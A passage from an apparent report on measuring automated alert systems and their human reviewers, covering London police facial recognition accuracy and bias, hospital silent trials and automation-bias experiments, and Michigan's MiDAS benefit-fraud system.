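The Met puts its false alert rate at 0.0003%, which is the number of false alerts divided by the number of faces scanned. Dividing by the number of alerts can give a very different figure. The British Transport Police began a trial at London railway stations in February 2026. By June they had scanned more than 330,000 faces and received one alert, which was false, according to *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), a statement by the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch. The false alert rate in that trial was therefore about 0.0003% of faces scanned, but 100% of alerts.

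| | Met, 2024–25 | Rail police, to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Faces scanned | Over 3 million | Over 330,000 |
| False alerts | 10 | 1 |
| False alerts per face | About 1 in 300,000 | About 1 in 330,000 |
| Correct alerts | At least 962, if each arrest followed one | 0 |
| Share of alerts that were false | At most about 1% | 100% |

The two forces had almost the same error rate per face, but nearly all of the Met's alerts were right, while the rail police's only alert was wrong. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that the rail trial eventually cost £320,000 and covered more than 500,000 faces. There was still one false match, and no arrests came directly from the software.

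The difference comes from the base rate. Suppose 100,000 people walk past a camera whose software finds 89% of the wanted people and wrongly flags one in 6,000 of the rest.

| Wanted people in the crowd | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 89 | 17 | 16% |
| 10 | 9 | 17 | 65% |
| 1 | About 1 | 17 | 95% |

The error rate per face is the same in every row. A passer-by can use it to judge the risk of a wrongful alert, but an officer deciding whether to stop somebody needs to know what share of alerts are false. That share depends on how many wanted people are likely to be in that street.

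### Volunteers in the crowd

Neither error rate covers the wanted people whom the software missed. If a suspect's face scores just below the threshold, the software deletes the data and the suspect walks on. The rail police's deployment records cannot show whether the lack of correct alerts means that nobody on the watchlist used those stations or that some did and the software failed to recognise them.

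To measure recall, a tester has to know who walked past. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, arranged this for the Met and South Wales Police by planting volunteers in the crowd, as described by Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*. The test went as follows:

1. The laboratory took photographs of 405 people, mostly extras from acting agencies plus some police cadets, in the style of a custody photograph.
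2. In July and August 2022, the volunteers walked past the cameras at five real deployments in London and Cardiff. Staff scanned a barcode on each volunteer's badge after every pass, which gave about 4,000 logged passes.
3. The police left the volunteers off the real watchlists so that they wouldn't set off alerts and interrupt the operation.
4. The laboratory later replayed the video against a test watchlist containing the volunteers and about 178,000 custody photographs of other people. Recall was the share of logged passes in which the software recognised the right volunteer.
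5. It then replayed the video against the custody photographs alone, so that any match with a volunteer was a mistake.

The software also matched members of the public with the custody photographs. Mansfield disregarded those matches because nobody knew whether they were correct. The police have the same difficulty with their own records.

A higher threshold reduces false alerts but misses more people on the watchlist. The last column below gives estimated false alerts for a watchlist of 10,000, close to the size the Met used at the time. Mansfield assumed that false alerts rise in proportion to the length of the list.

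| Threshold | Recall | Volunteers' passes with a false alert | Estimated false alerts per 100,000 passers-by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 79% | 0% | Fewer than 4 |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0.05% | Fewer than 4 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0.25% | 14 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.48% | 27 |
| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% | 65 |

At the software's default setting of 0.60, the laboratory raised recall to 89% by letting the software accept poorer images of faces. Estimated false alerts rose to 17 per 100,000, or about one in 6,000. The example of 100,000 passers-by uses these rates.

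The Met's operational rate of about one false alert in 300,000 faces is some 50 times lower. A threshold above 0.60 could explain much of the gap, but it would also lower recall. At 79% recall, the software would miss about one wanted person for every four it found. The length of the watchlist matters too. Computer Weekly's *British Transport Police start using live facial recognition* reports that Zoë Garbett, a member of the London Assembly, has pointed out that nearly every list the Met uses is longer than the one before.

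Recall in real operations is probably lower than in the test. The laboratory photographed the volunteers alongside the deployments, but the police may have only an old picture of a suspect. The laboratory also told the volunteers to walk through the camera's field of view without looking down at their phones, which someone avoiding the police has no reason to do.

The test also did not measure how officers respond to alerts. If the software recognises 89% of wanted people and officers act on 90% of those alerts, the software and officers together find about 80%. Measuring the officers' response would require putting volunteers on a live watchlist and seeing whether officers stopped them.

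The National Physical Laboratory (2026) reused the recordings to test a competing product, Corsight's Apollo 4, without recruiting another crowd.

### Who gets the false alerts

Mansfield counted how many volunteers from each ethnic group set off at least one false alert.

| Threshold | Asian | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.58 | 4 | 11 | 0 |
| 0.56 | 8 | 22 | 3 |
| Share of all passes | 26% | 29% | 45% |

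At a threshold of 0.56, black volunteers had significantly more false alerts than the other groups. At 0.60, Mansfield found no statistically significant imbalance and recommended that threshold or a higher one. But only six people had false alerts at 0.60, too few to show that the risk is equal across groups. None of the six was white. If the risk were equal, the chance of that would be about 3%, though this calculation tests a pattern noticed only after seeing the results. Big Brother Watch (2023) argued that the study had confirmed a bias and that the police could only mitigate it through their settings. That seems a fair reading of the false alerts. A higher threshold reduces false alerts for everyone, but the study contains no evidence that it removes the difference between groups.

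The differences in recall were smaller. At 0.60, with the more permissive image settings, the software recognised 91% of passes by Asian volunteers, 89% by white volunteers and 86% by black volunteers. Recall was 83% for black women and 90% for everyone else, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051). It was 84% for volunteers under 21 and 93% for those over 42. Age may not be the main reason for this gap, because most of the youngest volunteers were cadets who came on the busiest day, when taller people could block the camera's view of them. On that day, recall was 77% for people shorter than 170 cm and 91% for taller people.

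Eight of the ten people in the Met's false alerts were black, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. The Met replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance wasn't statistically significant. Statistical significance depends on what share of the people who walked past the cameras were black. If half were, the chance of eight or more in ten would be about 5%, and if a third were, it would be about 0.3%. The software deletes the data of everyone it doesn't match, so that share can't be worked out from the alerts alone. The watchlist also matters, because people are more likely to resemble someone on it if it contains many people of their own age, sex and ethnicity.

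Some people are also more likely than others to be falsely matched. In a related test on still photographs, one volunteer resembled five people in the custody records closely enough to score above 0.60. Such a person could be stopped repeatedly, which Thompson says he now fears.

### The 2019 study and the officer's check

The Met ran ten trials of live facial recognition between 2016 and 2019. Two University of Essex academics observed the last six alongside officers at the scene and published their findings in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (Fussey and Murray, 2019). The software produced 42 matches, but they could confirm only eight as correct "with absolute confidence", according to Good Morning America's *Over 80% of facial recognition suspects flagged by London's Met Police*.

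News reports took this to mean that four out of five people the system picked out were innocent. This slightly overstates the result, because a match that nobody could confirm was not necessarily wrong. The figure also covers only the software's matches, not what officers did with them. It would be the same whether the officers' check worked well and they dismissed all 34 unconfirmed matches, or the check was worthless and they stopped all 34 people.

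The researchers urged the Met to stop the trials. The force attacked their findings, as Tony Thompson (2019) reported in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*. It had declined to use its right of reply in the researchers' report, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Report raises human rights concerns over London Metropolitan police trial*.

The software has improved since then. For earlier versions, Mansfield cites a false alert rate of about one in 1,000 passers-by and a recall of 72%, with watchlists of 2,000 to 4,000. He estimates a false alert rate of one in 6,000 for the newer version, with a longer watchlist. The old rate of one in 1,000 passers-by can describe the same software as four unconfirmed matches out of five, although it sounds much better.

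Officers may stop someone even when they doubt the match, as Shaun Thompson found, and better software doesn't solve this problem. Stopping the wrong person does little harm to the officer and mostly harms the person stopped, whereas letting a wanted person go could get the officer blamed. Officers therefore have good reason to treat an alert as grounds for a stop and leave their doubts for later.

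According to the Met's annual figures, officers stopped six of the ten people flagged by false alerts, so their comparison of the images prevented at most four wrongful stops. We can't tell much about their skill from this without knowing how many correct alerts they turned down. An officer who ignored 40% of all alerts at random would be expected to do equally well on the false ones.

Comparing the faces is also hard, because the software searches thousands of photographs for a close resemblance, and the people it confuses tend to look alike to officers too. In January 2026, police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer, and held him for nearly ten hours after a search of stored photographs wrongly linked him to a burglary. Thames Valley Police said its officers had made their own visual assessment before the arrest, according to Biometric Update's report on the wider rollout. Automation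 bias might have contributed in both cases, but separating its effect from that of a strong resemblance requires a controlled experiment.

### What the Court of Appeal decided in Bridges

The University of Essex's *Met Police live facial recognition trial concerns* (2019) reports that Fussey and Murray thought it "highly possible" that a court would find the Met's trials unlawful. A year later, a court ruled against South Wales Police in a case brought by Edward Bridges with the support of the rights group Liberty. Bridges had been in Cardiff on two days in 2017 and 2018 when the force was using the technology.

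In August 2020, the Court of Appeal upheld three of his five grounds, according to Deka Chambers' *Judgment in Bridges* (2020). Tomlinson (2020), in *R (on the application of Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales*, summarises them:

- **Discretion.** The use of the technology interfered with the right to private life and was not "in accordance with law". The force had no clear criteria for whom it could put on a watchlist or where it could deploy the cameras, which left too much to individual officers.
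- **Data protection.** The force had not properly carried out its data protection impact assessment, a document that sets out the risks to people whose data an organisation plans to process.
- **Equality.** The force had not met the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their policies affect people of different races, sexes and other protected groups.

The first ground concerns decisions officers make before the camera is switched on. An officer who reviews an alert can reject a bad match but can't tell that somebody shouldn't have been on the watchlist. The judgment therefore required rules for these earlier decisions, which human review of alerts doesn't cover. On equality, the Met obtained government funding in August 2021 for the laboratory test that measured accuracy by sex, age and ethnicity.

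The Met rewrote its policy in September 2024, after Thompson had begun his case. The policy now allows deployments only at crime or missing-person hotspots, to protect major events and important sites, or where intelligence suggests that a particular person will be present. Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, argued that this still let officers use the cameras almost anywhere busy. The High Court disagreed and dismissed the claim in April 2026. Its press summary, *The King (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (2026), explains that clear rules on watchlists, locations and authorisation distinguish the policy from the one in Bridges.

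The judges considered only whether the policy limited discretion clearly enough, so their ruling is not a general approval of the technology. They refused to admit expert evidence on how effective the cameras were, and the claimants had not argued that the policy was disproportionate or breached the equality duty.

### New rules and more cameras since 2025

Britain still has no law specifically for police facial recognition. In December 2025, the Home Office, the department responsible for policing, described the existing rules as a "patchwork" that gave neither the police nor the public enough confidence. It opened a consultation that drew 13,845 submissions, according to Biometric Update's *UK plan to use LFR for immigration control tests limit of proportionality*. The same article reports that the government plans to use the technology for immigration enforcement too.

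In November 2026, the government announced its plans for the Police Reform Bill. The law would require deployments to be proportionate and based on intelligence, and a new regulator could pause them. Police would also need independent evidence that their software doesn't discriminate by age, sex or race, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*. Parliament has yet to pass these measures.

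Police forces have meanwhile expanded their use of the technology. From October 2025 to March 2026, the Met tested cameras mounted on street furniture in Croydon, in south London, while officers watched the output remotely. More than 470,000 people walked past, and the Met reported over 170 arrests and one false alert. It plans to put similar cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026. Essex Police paused its deployments in March 2026 over concerns about accuracy and bias, then revised its procedures and said it was ready to resume.

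The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, has since audited the Met and found that the force did not refresh its training in live facial recognition or officially record who had completed it, according to Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition*. This gap is serious because the system's main safeguard is an officer comparing two faces in a few seconds. The bias tests in the government's plan would cover only the software. A force could test its officers by mixing pairs of similar-looking strangers into its training alerts and counting how often the officers chose to make a stop.

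## Silent trials in hospitals

Medical AI rarely enforces anything. A model that reads a child's ultrasound gives an estimate, and a surgeon decides whether to operate. Operators of notify-only systems can still learn much from hospitals, because medical researchers use shadow modes as a research method. They run a model without showing its output to the treating doctors, follow what happens to the patients, and sometimes randomize which patients' doctors get an alert. They have also run controlled experiments on how people respond to a machine's mistakes, which we can't learn from police records of facial recognition alerts.

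### How a silent trial runs

A silent trial tests a model in silent mode on new patients. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in context*, list "silent evaluation" and "shadow trial" among its other names. It usually runs as follows:

1. Researchers freeze the model so that it stays the same throughout the trial.
2. The model receives each new patient's data from the hospital's own systems.
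3. Researchers store its predictions where the clinicians treating the patient can't see them.
4. The clinicians treat the patient as usual.
5. Researchers compare the predictions with what happened, such as a diagnosis or an operation.
6. The hospital decides whether to repair the model, drop it or put it into use.

*STEP* (2026), which presents software for running silent trials in pathology, points out that these trials can test accuracy as well as whether the data are available, the system runs reliably and predictions arrive in time to be useful. Old records are a poor test of timing because a completed file may include results that nobody had when the doctor made the decision.

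Clinicians in a silent trial can also see the output, as long as they decide first. *Real-world Deployment and Evaluation of PErioperative AI CHatbot (PEACH)* (2024) describes a chatbot for preparing patients for surgery at Singapore General Hospital. Five nurses and five junior doctors made each decision in the usual way before asking the chatbot. Its answer could not affect that decision, though it might have affected how they treated the next patient. The participants themselves judged whether the chatbot agreed with the supervising doctor, so the comparison wasn't blind.

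In a British trial described in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, radiologists never saw the AI's findings, and researchers reviewed them later using anonymised data. A wrong finding could not mislead anyone, but if the AI correctly marked a cancer that the radiologist had missed, the patient gained nothing from it at the time. A hospital could have a separate doctor check the most alarming predictions, though this would make the trial less silent.

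*Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026), a proposal for managing medical AI tools, argues that a successful silent trial does not by itself justify going live. It calls for acceptance criteria fixed in advance, named clinical and technical owners, a way to reverse the change and a list of unresolved risks. The tool would then be tested with clinicians who can see its output and keep the final decision.

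### A model that flagged every kidney

In *The silent trial* (2022), Kwong, Erdman and colleagues describe a model for infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by urine not draining properly. The model was tested at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. Some cases of hydronephrosis resolve on their own and others need surgery. Doctors usually repeat ultrasounds every few months, and some children also need a test that involves radiation and a catheter. The model estimated from an ultrasound whether the kidney was obstructed, which the researchers defined as the child eventually having surgery.

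They used AUROC to measure how well the model ranked the scans. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen obstructed kidney gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unobstructed one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing. They also set a threshold for flagging a scan, aiming for 90% recall because a missed obstruction could do serious harm.

| Test | Scans | AUROC | Recall | Unobstructed scans correctly cleared |
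|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old scans, original model | 20% of 1,643 | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent trial, original model | 523 | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| First silent trial, after repairs | 523 | 0.85 | 98% | 32% |
| Second silent trial, retrained model | 711 | 0.91 | 97% | 54% |

In the first silent trial, from August to December 2020, the model flagged every scan. If the hospital had started in notify-only mode, doctors would have received 523 alerts, 387 of them false.

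The researchers first suspected that the patient population had changed. Children in the trial were younger than those in the original data (35 weeks on average, compared with 61), and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right. But adjusting the model for age and side raised the AUROC only to 0.51.

The main fault was the image format. The model had learned from JPEG files, which compression slightly alters in ways people seldom notice, but the new images were PNG files. When the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs and loaded them again, the AUROC rose to 0.85. As with Wu's monitor, which had been processing only part of its input, the problem was in how the data reached the model.

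The researchers had developed the repair on the same scans that produced the 0.85, so that figure may be too favourable. They then retrained the model on both the old and new scans and tested it in a second silent trial, where it reached 0.91. The second result is better evidence, although the 711 scans came from only 202 children and the researchers treated repeat scans of the same child as independent.

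A model with an AUROC of 0.91 can still raise many false alerts. Only 75 of the 711 scans showed an obstructed kidney. At the chosen threshold, the model would have flagged about 73 of these and about 293 of the other 636, a precision of 20%. That may be acceptable if a flag only prompts a closer look, but not if it prompts an invasive test.

Kwong and colleagues also checked the model separately for boys and girls, among other groups. Its recall for girls was 100%, but this was measured on only six scans. Even if all six were independent, the true recall could be as low as 61% (the one-sided 95% limit). A silent trial large enough to test a model overall may still be too small to show that it is safe for every group.

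The researchers also surveyed 44 families, and 68% supported using AI in their child's care. The surgeons never saw the predictions, so the researchers could not observe how surgeons would respond to them.

### 75 trials without a common standard

Researchers led by Adelaide University published a review of silent trials in *Nature Health* this year. They found 75 trials in 16 countries, according to *STEP*. More hospitals have probably run silent trials than this count suggests, since a hospital that drops a failed model has little reason to publish the result.

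Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that the trials varied widely in their methods and measures, and that no formal guidelines exist. Some trials focused on measures of the AI that had no clinical use. Others reported the bare minimum and gave no details of how the model performed in a clinical setting. A hospital reading such a trial's report might learn that a model ranks patients well but not whether it identifies anyone the doctors would have missed. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, another review, also concludes that silent trials are not yet standardised.

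Melissa McCradden, a co-author of the review, wants silent trials to become mandatory before hospitals adopt AI tools. She also co-wrote the Toronto study and leads a project that is drafting guidance for such trials, so she isn't a neutral judge of their value. But the Toronto trial is strong evidence for them. Without it, the hospital could have put a useless model into its clinics because its test results looked excellent.

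### The same algorithm, shown and hidden

Seeing a model's output may change how clinicians treat patients. Whether that helps the patients is a separate question from whether the output is correct. In *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021) tested whether alerts helped at six US hospitals in the Yale New Haven Health System. Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function. Doctors often miss it, and it causes no symptoms that would draw their attention.

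An algorithm in the hospitals' record system looked for the injury by checking blood tests for a rise in creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys normally remove. The system randomly assigned each patient with a new case to one of two groups. For 3,059 patients, everyone who could order treatment saw a pop-up alert with a link to suggested tests when they opened the patient's record. For the other 2,971, the system logged the same alerts but didn't show them.

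| Within 14 days | Alerts shown | Alerts hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Injury got worse, dialysis or death | 21.3% | 20.9% |
| Death, all six hospitals | 8.9% | 8.9% |
| Death, four teaching hospitals | 7.9% | 9.0% |
| Death, two non-teaching hospitals | 15.6% | 8.6% |

Overall, the alerts didn't improve patients' outcomes. The relative risk of the main outcome was 1.02, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.93 to 1.13, so a small benefit or a small harm remains possible. The clinicians did notice the alerts. They ordered intravenous fluids for 38.4% of patients in the alert group and 34.8% in the other group, and they recorded the kidney injury more often (70% versus 63%).

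A silent trial would have made this algorithm look nearly perfect. Only 11 of the 6,030 patients turned out not to have the injury, all because of laboratory errors, which gives a precision of 99.8%. High precision was expected, because the program applies the standard definition to blood tests. But many doctors may have had no useful way to respond to a correct alert. Wilson and colleagues note that the condition has many causes and few proven treatments, and that the alert gave no advice specific to the patient.

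The deaths at the two non-teaching hospitals are harder to interpret. In the alert group, 59 of 379 patients died, about 27 more than the hidden-alert group's death rate would predict. The researchers had planned to compare hospitals, but they divided them into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the results, which can turn up a difference that is due to chance. But the difference was large (p = 0.003) and remained, though smaller, after they adjusted for how ill the patients were. The death rate at these hospitals two years earlier had also been 8.6%, so the hidden-alert group's rate wasn't unusually low.

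The researchers could not explain the deaths. Neither the extra fluids nor the number of other alerts accounted for them, so the trial doesn't directly support alert fatigue as the cause. The researchers suggest that alerts may have distracted staff from more important work or led them to act when waiting would have been better. They regard the finding as a hypothesis for further study, and two hospitals are too few to show that the lack of teaching was the reason.

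The trial's ethics boards had waived patients' consent, partly because they thought an alert was unlikely to affect anyone's welfare. Wilson and colleagues concluded that this assumption was wrong. Platforms and police forces that add alerts to their staff's work usually make the same assumption without testing it.

Later evidence on kidney alerts is mixed. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, combined 13 studies of 41,837 patients and found no reduction in deaths but a lower risk that the injury would get worse. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* counts ten earlier studies without random assignment, seven of which reported better outcomes for patients, while three randomised trials were less favourable. A hospital that compares its results before and after introducing alerts may credit them with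 improvements that had other causes.

### When the suggestion is wrong

The kidney algorithm was almost always right, so its trial provides little evidence about automation bias. To study that bias, researchers have to show people some wrong suggestions in cases where the correct answer is known. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly from an AI system. The first 10 ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

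| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. The effect may be a different size in a clinic. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the AI was simulated, so the experiment measured how people respond to advice they believe comes from an AI, not how they work with a real product. The radiologists also saw a suggestion with every mammogram, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would have done alone.

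In a newer experiment, ten readers examined 60 mammography cases unaided and again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool, while cameras tracked their eyes. Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham and colleagues published it in July 2026, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. *Automation bias in action*, an abstract by Taib, Partridge and colleagues that appears to describe the same experiment, gives the readers' median experience as 14 years.

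The tool had missed 14 of the cancers. On those cases, the readers' median recall fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it. They also looked at these images slightly less closely with the tool, with each eye fixation lasting 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56, but that change seems too small to explain the whole drop.

With the tool, the readers correctly cleared 39% of the 14 healthy cases it had wrongly marked, up from 21% without it. These images must have looked suspicious to people too, and a mark with a low score may have reassured the readers. Everyone read unaided first, so some of the changes could also have come from seeing the cases a second time, but a simple practice effect would not explain why recall fell so far.

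This matters for notify-only modes because a missing alert can also influence people. If the gardening forum's moderators come to rely on the agent, they may look less carefully at posts it hasn't flagged. Violations the agent misses would then be more likely to stay up than before the forum had an agent.

False alerts can still mislead people on other tasks. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans, including some on which an AI had marked normal features as possible aneurysms. The three inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable 19 times out of 30 when reading alone but 7 times out of 30 with the AI. The three very experienced readers gave that rating 19 times out of 30 either way. This suggests that experience protects against false alerts, but with three people in each group, it is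 weak evidence of how much.

Machine suggestions can also improve people's decisions. RSNA's *AI spots more lesions on mammograms* describes an experiment in which 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer. With AI support, the radiologists were more accurate and spent more time looking at the areas that contained lesions. An operator therefore needs to know whether the suggestions correct more mistakes than they cause.

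### Recording a judgement first

An operator can find out whether seeing the agent's verdict improves reviewers' decisions by having them record their own decision first. Suppose the forum's moderators do this for 1,000 posts and change their minds about 60 of them after seeing the verdict. A panel that doesn't know which decision came first judges those 60 and finds that 45 changes corrected a mistake and 15 introduced one, a net gain of 30 correct decisions. The panel doesn't need to review the other 940 posts, because the moderators' decisions on them didn't change.

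Automation bias is easy to misjudge without a record of what the clinician decided before seeing the AI's suggestion. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with doctors in training, counts any answer that matches the AI's wrong suggestion as automation bias. Participants might have made some of those mistakes without the AI.

Recording a judgement before seeing an AI's output makes changes of mind visible, but it doesn't stop people from deferring to the AI. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents assessed mammograms, saw an AI's output and could then revise their assessment. They changed some ratings because the AI's output showed them something they had overlooked, and others because they trusted the AI more than themselves. When only their confidence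 changed, the main reason was trust in the AI, so a reviewer can become surer of a decision without looking at the evidence again.

None of these experiments compares people who commit to an answer first with people who see the suggestion immediately, so it is unclear how much the order reduces automation bias. The extra step also takes time, and reviewers who know that a suggestion is coming may make a careless first guess. An operator could limit these drawbacks by asking for a first judgement on a random sample of cases, without telling reviewers in advance which cases will be followed by a suggestion.

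Other remedies have weaker support. According to RSNA's *AI bias may impair accuracy*, Dratsch proposed showing users the probability the system assigns to each output, teaching them how it reasons and making them feel accountable for their own decisions, but he tested none of these in his experiment. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase people's trust in wrong recommendations. It also reports that people defer more when a suggestion is harder to check. Giving a moderator the whole thread might therefore help more than a fluent explanation of why the agent flagged the post.

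Chen's team recommends that manufacturers set their tools to miss fewer cancers, since readers may dismiss false marks. But readers also take longer when there are more marks, spending a median of 25 seconds on a case with none and 34 seconds on one with four or more. The best time to show the suggestions is also unsettled. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports that researchers are comparing AI support that appears as soon as a radiologist opens an exam with support that appears only on request.

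### Testing the agent and testing the team

Let *a* be the share of cases in which the agent is right. Let *h*₁ be the share of those cases that the reviewer also gets right, and *h*₀ the share that the reviewer gets right when the agent is wrong. The reviewer's overall accuracy is then

*a* × *h*₁ + (1 − *a*) × *h*₀.

A silent trial measures only *a*. The other two numbers depend on how people respond to the agent, so an operator can measure them only by showing people its output.

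In Dratsch's experiment, the suggestions were right for 28 of the last 40 mammograms, or 70%. Using the accuracy figures above, the inexperienced radiologists would be right about 62% of the time, the moderately experienced 64% and the very experienced 71%. Only the very experienced group would do better than the suggestions, by about one point. Raising the system's accuracy by 20 points, from 70% to 90%, would raise the inexperienced group's accuracy by only 12 points. The gain could be smaller if they trusted a better system more and checked it less.

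Real advice can have the same disappointing effect. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* cites a trial in which 50 physicians made diagnoses. Help from a language model didn't significantly improve their performance, even though the model alone did better than they did. In another trial, the same kind of help did improve physicians' decisions about treatment. A silent trial of the model could not have shown in advance whether its help would improve physicians' performance.

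Notify-only mode cannot replace a silent trial either, because people's responses to the notifications affect the evidence used to judge the agent. In the Toronto study, a kidney counted as obstructed if the child had surgery. If surgeons had seen the model's predictions and operated on some children because of them, those predictions would have counted as correct, and the model would have seemed more accurate the more the surgeons deferred to it.

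An operator can start with a silent trial, which catches faults like the image format before anyone relies on the output. The operator can then copy Wilson's design and show alerts for a random half of the flagged cases while logging the rest. On the gardening forum, a panel that doesn't know which alerts the moderators saw could later judge all the flagged posts. Comparing the halves would show how many extra violations the alerts helped moderators remove, and how many harmless posts they removed because of an alert. The forum would have to show every alert about dangerous posts, such as links to malware, because hiding those alerts could hurt its members. It should also sample unflagged posts before and after the alerts begin, in case moderators have started to treat the absence of an alert as approval.

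The second test needs many more cases to measure final outcomes. Wilson and colleagues calculated that they needed about 2,500 patients in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a fall in bad outcomes from 24.5% to 19.6%. A small clinic or forum could not reach that many cases quickly, but it could measure whether people's decisions improve, which takes fewer. A new version of the agent needs another silent trial. The second test also needs repeating after a change in reviewers, a rise in workload or a redesign of the alert, because these can change *h*₁ and *h*₀ even if the agent stays the same.

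## Responsibility for the decision: Michigan's benefit-fraud system and the SCHUFA judgment

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a program called MiDAS (Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) to decide whether people had obtained benefits by fraud. The program decided many cases alone, and staff played some part in the rest. When the state reviewed the cases, it reversed 85% of the fraud findings the program had made alone and 44% of those involving staff. This unplanned comparison is much cruder than the tests hospitals can run, which randomize who sees a machine's output to measure its effect on their decisions.

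### From a wage report to a seized tax refund

Under Michigan law, fraud requires an overpayment that the claimant caused by an intentional falsehood or omission. MiDAS could calculate an overpayment, but nothing in its programming could establish what a claimant had intended. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a ruling in a case brought by five claimants, explains how the program reached findings of fraud anyway:

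1. Employers reported each worker's wages for the quarter. If the worker had also received benefits in that quarter, MiDAS flagged the case.
2. If the employer hadn't split the wages by week, MiDAS divided them equally among the quarter's 13 weeks.
3. MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. It asked whether they had intentionally given false information and why they thought they were entitled to benefits, with eight answers to choose from.
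4. If the claimant didn't reply within 10 days online or 14 days by post, MiDAS found fraud by default. It also found fraud if the claimant chose "I needed the money", even if they had denied any intent.
5. MiDAS demanded the overpaid benefits back, plus a penalty of two to four times that amount and interest of 1% a month.
6. If the claimant didn't appeal within 30 days, MiDAS demanded payment and then requested the person's tax refunds. If those didn't cover the debt, the agency took money from their wages.

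A dissenting judge in a later appeal, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc* (FindLaw), gives an example of the second step. Someone receives benefits in January, starts a job in March and earns $1,300 by the end of the month. MiDAS spreads the $1,300 over the quarter, so she appears to have earned $100 a week in January while claiming to be out of work.

One claimant's notice listed wages of $733.45 and an overpayment of $362 in each of 13 weeks, for a total overpayment of $4,706. The fourfold penalty added $18,824, raising the demand to $23,530. The identical weekly amounts suggest that her wages were averaged, although a fixed salary would look the same. She later admitted fraud in a bankruptcy settlement, so her case shows how the demand was calculated but is not a proven mistake.

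Many people never answered MiDAS's questions because they never saw them. MiDAS searched up to six years of past claims, and former claimants had little reason to keep checking their online accounts. The emails had instructions to check for correspondence but no mention of fraud. When letters came back as undeliverable, MiDAS kept sending mail to the same address. The program thus treated a missing reply as proof of intent, even though the message often hadn't arrived.

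The district court objected to a finding of fraud based only on averaged wages, but not to using averages to find cases worth investigating. The wage comparison could therefore have worked in notify-only mode, with an investigator asking the employer for weekly figures before accusing anyone. But the agency's contractor, CSG, had recommended automation partly because staff were reluctant to find fraud, which they viewed as "too punitive on the claimant".

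### What the two reversal rates show

*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017) gives the final figures for people who received a fraud penalty and didn't appeal.

| How the agency first handled the case | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
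| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |
| Both groups | 62,784 | 70% | 44,100 |

The older, better-known figure of 93% comes from a partial review reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) repeats it as the system's error rate and says about 40,000 people were wrongly accused. But in early 2017, 40,000 was the agency's count of everyone whose case it was reviewing. The final review covered 49,910 people, and the state didn't say how many of them it cleared.

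A reversal also doesn't mean that the claimant was owed the money. According to the Talent Investment Agency, in most reversed cases people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended fraud. MiDAS had often detected a real overpayment but applied the wrong accusation and penalty. This is similar to the case of the forum moderator who agrees that a post is advertising but thinks it deserves only a warning.

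The figures can't establish that investigators halved the error rate. The agency didn't assign cases at random, so investigators may have received stronger ones. The figures also leave out everyone whom an investigator cleared at the time, so the published rate of 44% could mean that investigators cleared many people or none. If 85 of every 100 cases sent to investigators were wrong, as in the other group, and investigators never cleared a real fraudster, they would have had to clear 73 of the 85 to bring the share of wrong findings down to 44%. If only 44 of every 100 cases were wrong to begin with, the rate would be the same with nobody cleared.

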